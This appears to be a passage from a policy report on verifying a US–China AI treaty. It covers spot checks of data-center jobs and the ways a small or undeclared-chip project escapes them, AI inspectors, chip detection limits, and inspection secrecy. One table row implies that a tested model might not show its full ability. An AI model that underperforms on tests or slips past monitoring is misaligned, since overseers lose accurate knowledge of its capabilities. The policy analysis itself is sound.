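|---|---|---|
| Score or warning line | The tested model is the one in use, and the test drew out its full ability | Secure access to the model, private tasks, tests after each major change |
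| Several indicators | The laboratory's records are complete and honest | Work logs, interviews, whistleblowers |
| Rate limit | Scores for successive internal models are comparable | Stored older models, a shared set of tasks |
| Computing limit | Where the chips are and how much training they have done | Chip registers, power meters, satellite images, spot checks |
| Ban on autonomous research, or pacing | What the chips are running and who approves the work | Spot checks, work logs, interviews, AI inspectors |

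In a spot check, inspectors rerun a small random sample of the jobs that a data center has recorded and check whether the results match. If they rerun 1% of jobs, they will almost certainly rerun at least one job from a forbidden project spread over 1,000 jobs, but they will miss a project that fits into ten jobs 90% of the time. The method also fails if the forbidden work ran on undeclared chips.

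An AI inspector would read secret material inside the other side's systems, report only whether a breach occurred, and then have its memory wiped. Both governments would have to trust the same AI. IFP considers none of these technologies mature, and by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide work on them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop.

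Until then, a treaty would depend on people visiting buildings. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data center with 100,000 advanced chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their limit of 16 chips is therefore far below what a government could confidently enforce against a state hiding chips.

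### Can anyone count and cap a general-purpose technology?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) develop the National Institute for Public Policy's objection that AI is not a class of weapons. In their example, one model might help a lawyer, a scammer and a biologist on the same day, and an inspector's inventory would not change. (They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing this example.) They expect China to sign a treaty and ignore it, while American companies obey because courts would enforce it. They also argue that China would gain from any slowdown because it is behind. Instead of a treaty, they would deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

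The example is a strong argument against a treaty that tries to count dangerous models, but a much weaker one against a treaty that counts chips. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on knowing where chips go, and they admit that smuggling and cloud services let people evade current export controls. People could evade a treaty in similar ways, but inspectors would at least have a right to enter the data centers.

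Fears of cheating have sometimes been justified and sometimes not. In the test-ban case, poor calibration explained much of the evidence against the Soviet Union. But the Soviets ran an enormous secret biological weapons program in breach of a 1972 convention that had no inspection system. This is a good reason to distrust promises without inspections, though it is less clear that inspections would have worked. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) cites research noting that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, whereas a missile silo is easy to recognize. He places AI between the two, because a large training cluster is visible but the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work.

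### Why would the leader give warning?

Daley considers a more modest treaty in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size but may still carry it out. These declarations would make surprise less likely without limiting either country's training. He concedes that the treaty would not appeal to a leader who expects a lasting monopoly, since the warning would give the rival time to respond.

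Suppose the leader sees a 30% chance of winning a lasting advantage through secrecy and a 10% chance that its rival will do so, and counts victory as a gain of 100 and defeat as a loss of 100. If mutual warning prevented both outcomes, the leader would give up an expected gain of 30 and avoid an expected loss of 10. It would sign only if the treaty brought other benefits worth at least 20, such as a lower risk of sabotage. If both chances were 20%, even a small extra benefit would be enough. Mutual warning is therefore easiest to agree on when neither side is confident of winning, so governments would do better to negotiate before one pulls far ahead.

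Inspections can also expose a state's secrets. While checking the size of a training run, inspectors might learn how quickly the state can mobilize its chips, where it has shortages and which sites do military work. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access. The restrictions raise doubts about compliance, which opponents of the treaty use to demand more intrusive inspections, and those demands increase the fear of spying. Better AI tools can make this worse by helping inspectors extract secrets from data that looks harmless.

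In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The two sides did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the inspected state can check exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks of sensitive information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works across a whole treaty against a determined state. Daley also wants the United States and China to test inspection methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists spent two decades preparing the verification system for the later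 comprehensive nuclear test ban, so an AI version would need much shorter cycles. IFP suggests that the two countries could use their September 2026 dialogue on AI risks to begin discussing which technologies they would use. Comparing results on an open-weight model would be a low-risk first exercise, since neither government would have to reveal a secret model.
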